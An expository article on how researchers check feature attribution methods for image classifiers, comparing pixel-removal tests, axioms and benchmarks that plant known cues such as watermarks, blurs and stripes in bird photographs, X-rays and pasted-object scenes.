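# Ground-truth benchmarks for feature attribution methods in image classifiers

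## What attribution methods produce and why they are hard to check

Feature attribution methods score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". Developers use these scores to find out which parts of an image the classifier relies on. The scores can be wrong, and they are hard to check because nobody knows the correct scores for ordinary photographs. Researchers who build ground-truth benchmarks therefore change the images so that they know in advance which pixels are decisive, then check whether a method scores those pixels highly.

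*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical neural network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images. The images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, and only the centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner. Because the centre sees many more cancer cases, the timestamp is far more common on images with cancer. The network can score well by detecting the timestamp, but it would then be useless at a hospital that stamps every image or none.

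A developer who already suspected the timestamp would not need an attribution method. They could test for reliance directly by checking whether the network's predictions for the same X-ray change when the timestamp is removed. But nobody can list beforehand every possible cue, meaning any property of an image that a model could use to predict the label. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, researcher Serena Booth gives image resolution as an example of a cue that people may not perceive but a network can still exploit. So the developer computes an attribution map, an array of scores the size of the image, and hopes it will give high scores to any cue the network relies on, such as the timestamp in the top-left corner. If the scores in that corner are low, either the network ignores the timestamp or the method has missed it, and the developer cannot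 tell which from the map alone.

### How the methods compute their scores

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class, called a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Most attribution methods explain the logit of a single class, usually the predicted one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

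The oldest of the methods that later sections discuss is called simply Gradient. In a linear model the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel moves the result. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the logit $S_c$:

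$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

These derivatives form the gradient. Each measures how much a tiny change in one pixel would change the logit, and a single backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, while Zhou and colleagues add the three absolute values.

Gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivatives can change sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. Zhou and colleagues used 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation was 15% of the image's range of pixel values.

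Averaging nearby gradients does not cure a different weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1. All of the rise happens before $x$ reaches 1, however, and at $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient there is zero and $x$ appears not to matter. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of content, often a black image, and collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image. Let $z_t = x' + t\,(x - x')$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, $F$ the classifier's output and $\partial_i F$ its derivative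 with respect to pixel $i$. The score of pixel $i$ is the average of this derivative over the line, times the distance between the pixel's baseline value and its actual value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F(z_t)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the function. In general, the scores over all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. But with a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero however much the classifier depends on it.

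GradientSHAP reduces the dependence on one baseline by drawing many baselines from the data and averaging the results. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs from their entire test set. "SHAP" refers to the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player with their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join the game. GradientSHAP approximates this value, treating pixels as the players.

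Deconvolution and Guided Backprop also send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, but they change what happens at each ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only where its forward-pass input was positive. Deconvolution, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), ignores that condition and lets the backward signal through wherever the signal itself is positive. Guided Backprop requires both the input and the backward signal to be positive. Both methods are meant to give a cleaner picture of what raised the output, but the result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

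Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit over the input pixels by working backward through the network one layer at a time. Each unit splits the amount it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connecting weight, in the basic rule). The total stays the same from layer to layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists several variants of the splitting rule, and users often apply different ones to different layers.

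Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to its cells, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

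Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps show soft blobs where gradient maps show specks.

LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It hides random selections of these patches and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is the score for every pixel in it.

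### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Maps from different methods often have little in common. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) correlated the maps of many methods, pixel by pixel, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The average correlation was 0.48 for one common network (ResNet-50) and 0.22 for a newer one (ConvNeXt-tiny). Some of the disagreement may come from resolution, since a blob and a cloud of specks correlate poorly even when they cover the same object. Maps can also disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half if the baseline is $(0,0)$, but gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ everything if the baseline is $(1,0)$. Both results are correct because each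 explains the change from a different baseline. Still, a developer with one map that highlights the timestamp and another that doesn't has to know which to act on.

The easiest way to choose between attribution methods is to look at their maps. Smilkov and colleagues did this openly because they had no ground truth. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. By that standard, SmoothGrad beat both Gradient and Integrated Gradients. The researchers also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be the ones that determine the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide them. Their finding that derivatives fluctuate is a reason to distrust any single gradient, but it does not show that the average is right.

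Such an inspection measures plausibility, the degree to which a map looks right to people. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what the model does. A network and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, so agreement with human judgement supports only the map's plausibility, as Zhou and colleagues argue.

Object outlines seem to offer a firmer check, because people have drawn them for large collections of photographs and a computer can count how much of a map falls inside. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and they turned their maps into bounding boxes for a 2013 localisation contest. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the network behind the maps had trained on class labels alone, so maps of this kind clearly carry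 some information about where objects are.

However, an object's outline can be too large or in the wrong place to serve as an answer key. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and found the classifier most sensitive to the wheel, so a faithful map of that prediction should leave much of the car unmarked. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a butterfly on a leaf in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. Scoring the map against the butterfly's outline would count those pixels as mistakes, even though the leaf may well have helped the classifier. Nieradzik and colleagues object to outlines on principle, because an outline records which regions a network should use, whereas the map is supposed to show which ones it does use.

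In the X-ray example, suppose a radiologist outlines the tumour, but the network relies on the timestamp in the top-left corner. A faithful map highlights the timestamp and fails the test because it doesn't match the outline. A map that highlights the tumour gets a perfect score, so the developer releases a network that relies on the timestamp.

### Removing pixels

Two substitutes for ground truth have become common, both based on the idea that removing important pixels should make the classifier perform worse. The first, often called deletion, uses the already trained model. The tester ranks the pixels by their attribution scores, blackens the highest-ranked ones, runs the classifier again and repeats this until the whole image is black. The faster the probability of the class falls, the better the map is judged to be. Insertion reverses the process, starting with an empty or blurred image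 and restoring the original pixels, so a faster rise in probability indicates a better map.

Blackened images differ from the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone. Nieradzik and colleagues try to avoid this by instead making small changes to all pixels, computed to mislead the classifier. SmoothGrad ranks best of 16 methods on their measure. The ranking still depends on how the output changes when pixels are altered, with no independent record of which pixels the classifier used.

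Redundant cues cause trouble even if the altered images look perfectly natural. Zhou and colleagues point to the OR function, whose output is 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. Let both inputs be active:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Remove $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Then remove $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to produce the function's full output, a test that removes them one at a time gives all the credit to whichever it removes second. The function treats the two inputs exactly alike, and a Shapley value with zero as the baseline gives each of them half the credit. If there is also a third input that the function ignores, a map that ranks $x_1$ first and a map that ranks the irrelevant input first get the same result after one removal, because the output doesn't drop in either case. The same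 would happen with an X-ray that has the timestamp printed in two corners, if either copy were enough for the network.

The second substitute, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deals with the unnatural images by training a new network on them. The tester masks the highest-scoring share of pixels in every image of the dataset, trains the new network on the masked images, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with randomly chosen pixels masked. If the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones, accuracy should fall further than with random masking. Sarpong and Commey count this among the more defensible tests because it controls for the shift in the data, though each measurement requires a full training run.

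But the retrained network is a different model from the one the map describes. Suppose the cancer centre's images also have a thin grey border, which predicts the label as well as the timestamp does, and that the original network uses only the timestamp. A correct map highlights the timestamp, and the tester masks it. The retrained network learns to use the border instead and reaches the same accuracy, so the test implies that the timestamp was unimportant and the map was wrong. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that retraining can reject a true attribution whenever a second feature supports the same accuracy as the first. Large image collections contain many overlapping cues, so this situation is not unusual.

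### Planting a known cue

Sundararajan and colleagues also found attribution methods hard to check, because no empirical test they could think of separated errors caused by the altered images, the model and the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are mathematical conditions, such as completeness, that a method should meet. Axioms rule out some methods, but they don't show whether a particular map would have revealed the timestamp to the developer.

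If experimenters know what a model uses to classify images, an error in an attribution map must come from the attribution method. Zhou and colleagues know this because they add the cue themselves. They take real photographs, change a known part of each (with a blur, a dimmed centre, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark) and tie the change to the label, creating what they call a semi-natural dataset. They then train a network on this dataset and measure how much of the attribution map falls on the part they changed.

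A network may not use a cue planted in its training images. A network trained on X-rays with added timestamps, for example, could still rely on the signs of disease, and an attribution map that gave no importance to the timestamp would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore also change the labels so that the original image content no longer predicts them well, and only a network that uses the planted cue can reach high accuracy.

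## How an edit to a photograph creates a labelled region

An edit is a controlled change to part of a photograph, such as a blur or a watermark. A program makes the change, so it can also record where the change is, and a benchmark uses that record as its answer key. Zhou and colleagues, who call an edit a "manipulation", write it as a function $q$ that takes an edit $m$ and a photograph $x$ and returns the edited photograph $q(m,x)$. The effective region of the edit is the set of pixels $i$ at which the two photographs differ:

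$$\phi_m(x) = \{\, i : q(m,x)_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

If the program prints a timestamp on an X-ray, the effective region consists of the pixels that the printing changes. Leaving a photograph alone also counts as an edit, the blank edit, and its region is empty. A dataset can contain several edits, for example a different one for each class. The joint effective region is the union of all their regions:

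$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_m \phi_m(x)$$

The tester measures how much of an attribution map falls inside the joint region. This works only if the edits are local, meaning they leave part of each photograph unchanged. If an edit changed every pixel, the region would be the whole image and every map would fall inside it.

The pixels outside the joint region must also carry no information about the edit. Zhou and colleagues argue that two earlier benchmarks, by Yang and Kim (2019) and by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), break this condition because they cut objects out along their outlines. Adebayo and colleagues tied the backgrounds of dog and bird pictures to the label and expected a correct map to cover only the background. But a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that the object is a dog, so a map that covers everything except the dog could come from a network that recognises the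 dog's outline. Zhou and colleagues instead use circles, stripes and rectangles, which reveal nothing about the object in the photograph.

### The bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a classifier that seems to perform better than people on a hard task, until somebody discovers that it relies on an accident of data collection. They therefore needed a task that is hard without the accident. They trained a common image network, ResNet-34, on an existing collection of bird photographs called CUB-200-2011 and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most often:

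- Brandt's cormorant and pelagic cormorant
- long-tailed jaeger and pomarine jaeger
- common tern and Forster's tern
- common raven and fish crow

They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and cropped the centre of each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. For each species, they used 1,000 photographs for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

The new photographs are also hard to classify. Based on the counts published by Zhou and colleagues, a ResNet-34 choosing among all eight species classifies about 58% of the test photographs correctly, and most of its errors mistake one species in a pair for the other. Of the 100 fish crows, it classifies 40 correctly and 37 as common ravens.

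Each experiment uses only two of the species, usually a pair that is easy to confuse. After the program changes the labels, it edits the photographs in one of the new classes and leaves those in the other class unchanged.

### The five edits

Zhou and colleagues designed five edits, each imitating something that could go wrong when people collect photographs. These accidents should normally be unrelated to the label, but they can become correlated with it, especially when researchers gather images from the web or through crowdsourcing.

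Peripheral blur softens everything outside a central circle in the photograph. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel there with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and with a larger standard deviation the average covers a wider area. This kind of blur occurs in real photographs when the camera moves, or when a photographer blurs the surroundings to draw attention to the subject.

Central dimming darkens the inside of a circle, most strongly at the centre and gradually less towards the edge. The program expresses each colour as hue, saturation and brightness, then lowers the brightness. This imitates differences in the time of day or the artificial light on the subject.

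The striped hue shift changes the colours in a vertical stripe. The program raises the hue and then lowers it along a sine curve from the top of the stripe to the bottom. Errors in converting between colour encodings can distort colours in a similar way.

Striped noise also affects a vertical stripe, but it replaces randomly chosen pixels with random colours. It imitates damage from lossy compression or data lost in transmission.

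The watermark is the text "IMG" followed by four random digits, printed at a random place inside a rectangle. The letters are white and the digits black, so at least part of the text should stand out against most backgrounds. Photographers and organisations often put similar text on their pictures.

Every edit has one setting for its visibility, with five levels, and separate settings for its region:

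| Edit | Region | Settings for the region | Setting for visibility | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral blur | Outside of a circle | Radius | Standard deviation of the filter, in pixels | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Central dimming | Inside of a circle | Radius | Drop in brightness at the centre (scale 0 to 1) | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 |
| Striped hue shift | Vertical stripe | Two edges | Size of the shift (scale 0 to 1) | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 |
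| Striped noise | Vertical stripe | Two edges | Probability of replacing a pixel | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 |
| Watermark | Rectangle | Two opposite corners | Font size, in pixels | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |

The hue scale runs once around the colour circle, so the largest shift, 0.25, is a quarter of the circle, which turns red into a yellowish green.

### Region size and visibility

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a full-height stripe 56 columns wide covers 12,544 of the 50,176 pixels, or 25% of the image. An attribution map that scattered its scores at random would therefore put about 25% of them in the stripe. For the circular edits, a circle with a radius of 80 pixels covers about 40% of the image. The labelled region is this circle for central dimming and the remaining 60% of the image for peripheral blur.

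Now suppose the program fills the stripe with noise. It replaces 2% of the stripe's pixels (about 251) at the lowest visibility and 10% (about 1,254) at the highest. Zhou and colleagues count every pixel that the random edit could have changed, so the effective region is the whole stripe. Read literally, their formula would count only the replaced pixels, and the region would be five times as large at the highest visibility as at the lowest.

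Zhou and colleagues keep the region the same at every visibility level, which they call crucial for a fair comparison. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a method finds a large watermark more easily than a small one. If the larger font came with a larger rectangle, say 20% of the image instead of 10%, even a random map would put twice the share of its scores inside the rectangle. The tester could mistake this for an effect of visibility. They therefore train networks in groups of five, where every network has the same type of edit and the same region but a different visibility.

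Zhou and colleagues point out that faint edits matter most in practice, because people are likely to notice obvious ones when they look through a dataset. A faint edit could help one method and hinder another. LIME, for example, might fail to separate a faint edit from its surroundings when it divides the image into patches. A gradient-based method might benefit, because a network that responds to a small difference in the pixels may have larger gradients there.

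### A watermark in a random place

The benchmark labels the watermark's whole rectangle, although the text fills only a small part of it. In one set of experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the rectangles covered 31% of the image on average, or about 15,600 pixels. Text in a box of 60 by 15 pixels would cover 900 pixels, less than 6% of a rectangle that size.

The labelled region covers the whole rectangle because of the photographs without a watermark. To recognise one of them by its missing watermark, a network has to rule out text anywhere in the rectangle, so a smaller region would leave out some of the evidence. The tester could label only the text in the photographs that have a watermark, but the two classes would then have regions of very different sizes, and their results would be hard to compare.

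The benchmark doesn't penalize errors inside the rectangle. A map that misses the watermark and highlights a twig elsewhere in the rectangle scores the same as one that highlights the watermark exactly. A perfect score therefore shows that the map highlights the right part of the photograph, but not that it highlights the watermark itself.

A larger labelled rectangle makes the test easier to pass. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, also vary the position of a translucent watermark and note that information about its absence is then spread across the whole image. If a tester labelled every place where such a watermark could have been, the region could cover the entire photograph, and any attribution would then pass.

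### Deciding by absence

The joint region applies to every photograph in the dataset, including the unedited ones. In the X-ray example, a network might predict "no cancer" for an X-ray because its top-left corner has no timestamp. A correct map would highlight that corner. That X-ray received the blank edit, so a region based only on its own edit would be empty, and the correct map would fail the test.

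The same problem arises when both classes carry an edit. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every positive photograph has a watermark along the top edge and every negative photograph has one along the bottom edge. A network could use only the top edge, classifying a photograph as positive if it has a watermark there and negative if it doesn't. A correct map for a negative photograph would then highlight the top edge, although the watermark is at the bottom. A tester who counts only the region of the bottom watermark would give this map no credit. Zhou and colleagues consider this a second flaw in the benchmarks by Yang and Kim and by Adebayo and colleagues, which often use only the region of the edit that belongs to the target class.

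Another network could check only the bottom edge and be just as accurate. Its correct map for the same negative photograph would highlight the bottom edge. The tester can't tell from accuracy which edge a network checks, so they have to accept either map as correct.

Accepting both edges also allows some wrong maps to pass. If a network uses only the bottom edge, a map that highlights the top edge is wrong, but all of its attribution scores still fall inside the joint region. The bird experiments avoid this problem because they edit only one class, so there is only one edited region.

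### What a local edit cannot represent

Some cues, such as image resolution and overall lightness, are properties of the whole photograph, so a benchmark built from local edits cannot test whether a method would reveal them. When Clark and colleagues darken or brighten entire photographs, they have no region to mark, so they measure how much of the attribution goes to the lightness channel rather than to hue or saturation.

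The five edits are also all artefacts, whereas scientists may hope to use an attribution map to find a real feature that nobody knew was important, such as an unknown sign of disease. Zhou and colleagues suggest generating more realistic features by inpainting, in which a generative model fills part of an image with content that matches the surroundings.

Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, apply this idea to MRI scans of the brain. The user marks one or more boxes on a scan of a healthy brain, and a generative model paints lesions inside them. In one version, the model learns what lesions look like from scans labelled only "healthy" or "pathological". The other version adapts Stable Diffusion, a model that already generates ordinary images. Because Stable Diffusion can slightly alter the rest of the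 scan, a final step restores the original pixels outside the boxes. With $x$ for the original scan, $g$ for the generated one, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, the result is

$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot g$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. All changes are therefore inside the boxes, and the tester knows the region as exactly as with a stripe.

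It is less clear how realistic the lesions are. The models learned from scans whose lesions were themselves artificial, made of smoothed noise, so they can only be expected to imitate those. Some outputs of the Stable Diffusion version show missing tissue or other structures instead of a lesion. Wilming and colleagues also compared whole sets of scans using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is smaller when two sets look more alike:

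| Version | Edited scans to lesion scans | Healthy scans to lesion scans |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 41.69 | 41.75 |
| Stable Diffusion | 7.61 | 5.84 |

In both versions, the scans with painted-in lesions were not clearly closer to the lesion scans than healthy scans were. Wilming and colleagues reply that the distance depends mostly on the unchanged background, so it is a poor measure of the lesions.

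Inpainting can also add an unintended cue. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rejects it for testing programs that detect AI-generated images, because the area a diffusion model paints contains the same kind of trace that these programs detect. A classifier trained on inpainted lesions might likewise learn the diffusion model's trace rather than the look of a lesion. The trace would be inside the box, so the labelled region would still be correct, but the cue would again be an artefact. A tester could reduce this risk by using the same model to paint healthy tissue into the scans of the other class, so that both classes contain the trace.

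## Whether classifiers use a cue that predicts the label

A classifier may not use a planted cue even if the cue matches the label in every training image. If a network does not use the timestamp on an X-ray, a benchmark that requires high attribution scores on the timestamp would wrongly fail a correct map. Researchers therefore have to show that the network relies on the cue, and they cannot use attribution maps as evidence because those maps are what they want to test.

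### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, an early benchmark of this kind. Yang and Kim cut objects out of one photograph collection and pasted them at random places onto scenes from another. They used ten object classes, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten scene classes, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations.

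Every image has two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels. Each object appears equally often in every type of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help a network name the scene. They checked this by removing the objects, after which the object network's accuracy fell to chance and the scene network's didn't fall. When they replaced the scenes with grey pixels instead, the reverse happened.

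Yang and Kim do not claim to know the correct score for any pixel. They claim only that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and they test whether attribution maps reflect this. Let $g_c(f,x)$ be the average score that a map gives to the pixels of region $c$, for network $f$ and image $x$, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. Let $G_c(f)$ be the mean of $g_c$ over correctly classified images. The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images:

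$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_{\text{object}}) - G_c(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Here $c$ is the object's region, so a good method should have a large contrast score. A useless map of zeros would pass a simpler test that only required low scores on objects the scene network doesn't need.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network and compares each image with a copy that lacks the object. For 86.7% of the correctly classified images, the network became more confident when Yang and Kim removed the object to reveal the scene behind it. The object should therefore receive less attribution than the part of the scene it hides. The rate is the percentage of images for which this holds, and a randomly chosen region gets about 50%.

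For the input independence rate, a program searches for a dog-like patch $\delta$ that barely changes the network's output. It minimises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 - \eta\,\|\delta\|_2 + R$$

The first term keeps the logits the same, the second stops the patch from shrinking to nothing, and $R$ keeps the pixel values valid and the patch in place. The rate is the percentage of images in which adding the patch changes the average score of its region by less than 10%.

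Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. Gradient did well on the two rates but had a low contrast score. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like patch much more attribution than the original region in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim count this as an error because the patch has no effect on the output. However, the network may still use the patch when the output doesn't change. For example, the dog's ears could raise a logit by as much as its tail lowers it, and a map that marked both would be right.

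Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. They pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, bamboo forest, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten, and trained a network on each version. The more classes contained the dog, the less it helped identify the scene. Removing the dog from the bamboo forest images generally reduced accuracy on that class by less as the dog became more common. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this trend. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed and showed the dog's edges throughout.

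### Dogs in a bamboo forest

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made the background a perfect predictor of the label by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. Given skies and forests without any animals, the network still predicted the matching class 97% of the time, and they concluded that it had learned to use the background.

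They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two answer keys. One put all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. The other weighted the first key by the attribution map of the same background without the animal. They scored each map's similarity to a key with the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with the weighted key. With the unweighted key, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

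VarGrad, one of these variants, had the highest score with the weighted key (0.98) and almost the lowest with the plain one (0.075). The weighted key contains attribution scores, so a method can score well by producing similar maps with and without the animal. A high score with this key is therefore weak evidence that the method identified the right pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers.

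### The objections to both benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the 2020 dog and bird data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. This undermines the answer keys, under which any attribution on the animal is an error. The 97% accuracy shows that the background is enough for the network to classify an image, but the animal may be enough too, so a correct map for a photograph with both could divide the attribution between them. The cut-out outlines described in the previous section are another problem.

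Zhou and colleagues similarly object that a network trained on BAM to classify scenes can always rely on the scene alone, even if an object also predicts the label. This objection applies to the experiment in which the dog appears in only some scene classes. Yang and Kim measured how much accuracy fell without the dog, but Zhou and colleagues question such measurements because the altered images differ from the training data. If every bamboo forest in the training images contained a dog, the network may misclassify one without a dog simply because it was not trained on such images.

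The objection is weaker against BAM's main comparison, between the object network and the scene network. The objects carry no information about the scene label, so using them would not help the scene network predict it. The scene network's failure on grey backgrounds is also less likely to be due to unfamiliar images, since the object network classified the same images without any loss of accuracy.

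### Adding and removing the cue

If testers can add a cue to an image or remove it, they can measure reliance without an attribution map. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a small example in lecture notes that he wrote largely with an AI model. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. One network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 unaltered training images per class. Another learned from the same kind of images, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every car image. Birchfield then measured the accuracy of both networks on test images with and without the square:

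| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| No square | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Square on every car | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The network trained without the square is a control. Its accuracy changes by only 3 points, so the square itself doesn't make the photographs much harder to classify. The other network's accuracy changes by 35 points, which shows that it relies on the square.

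These accuracies also show that the network uses more than the square. An accuracy of 98.0% makes sense only if the marked test set has squares only on cars, since the network would call a cat with a square a car. If half the test images are cats, the network must classify at least 96% of them correctly to reach 98.0%. The cats are the same in both test sets, so an accuracy of 63.0% on clean images means that the network recognises between 26% and 30% of the cars without squares. A network that used only the square would recognise none of them, and its accuracy would be 50%.

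Birchfield also checked whether the highest point of each attribution map fell inside the square. For the network trained with the square, it did in 96% of marked images with Gradient and 100% with Grad-CAM. On clean images, which had no square, the highest point fell in the same corner in 56% of images with Gradient and 92% with Grad-CAM. These maps could also be correct, because the network can use the square's absence as evidence for a cat. For the network trained without the square, the highest point never fell in that corner of a marked image.

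### The spurious score

Accuracy depends on how many images of each class the tester marks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a more direct measure, the spurious score. They tie a cue to one class $j$ during training, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. They then take images without the cue that the network assigns to some other class, add the cue and count how many move to class $j$. If $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the cue added, the score is

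$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose the network assigns 180 untagged X-rays to older age groups. If adding the tag moves 162 of them to the youngest group, the score is 162/180, or 0.9.

Adebayo and colleagues used three cues: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and "normal" only if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The gap between the thresholds keeps networks that partly rely on a cue out of the comparison.

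Birchfield's example allows a partial estimate of the score. The network trained with squares misses 70% to 74% of the clean cars but at most 4% of the marked ones, so adding the square corrects at least 94% of the network's mistakes on cars. The full spurious score also requires adding the square to cat images and counting how many the network then classifies as cars.

A high spurious score shows that the cue can override the rest of the image, but not that the network ignores the rest. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless use a ground truth that assigns all the attribution to the cue. A low score doesn't rule out that the network uses the cue, because a cue can raise the probability of a class without changing the prediction.

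### How common the cue has to be

Real cues rarely appear in every image of a class. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) took ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras and varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark in a random corner. They trained a network for each share and compared its accuracy on clean and watermarked test images.

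The two accuracies stayed close until more than 25% of the training zebras had a watermark. Beyond that, the difference grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse, so its accuracy was 100% on the watermarked test set and 50% on the clean one.

The attribution maps showed the watermark earlier. Hinns and Martens used a segmentation program to find twelve named parts of each picture, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, and averaged the scores of an LRP map within each part. They then ranked the parts and averaged the ranks over many pictures. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra pictures had it, although the eyes and other parts of the animal still ranked high. Hinns and Martens conclude that the network was already learning the watermark alongside real features,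 and that accuracy did not reveal this.

Their explanation is plausible because a network can use a watermark without becoming more accurate. If it already recognises a zebra by its stripes, a watermark that also points to "zebra" cannot make its answer more correct. But the maps could also have highlighted the watermark because it is visually prominent, whether or not the network used it. The spurious score would help decide between the two explanations, because it counts how many horse images the network classifies as zebras once the watermark is added.

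### Which cues networks prefer

A person can't predict whether a network will use a cue from how easy the cue is to see. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier work showing that image networks are unusually likely to use texture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues regard many failures of deep learning as symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as "a timestamp means cancer".

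Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how well it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) gives a formal definition of predictivity for two classes with labels $y_n$ of $+1$ and $-1$. It is the fraction of the $N$ images for which the sign of the feature $f_i$ matches the label:

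$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} f_i(x_n) = y_n\big]$$

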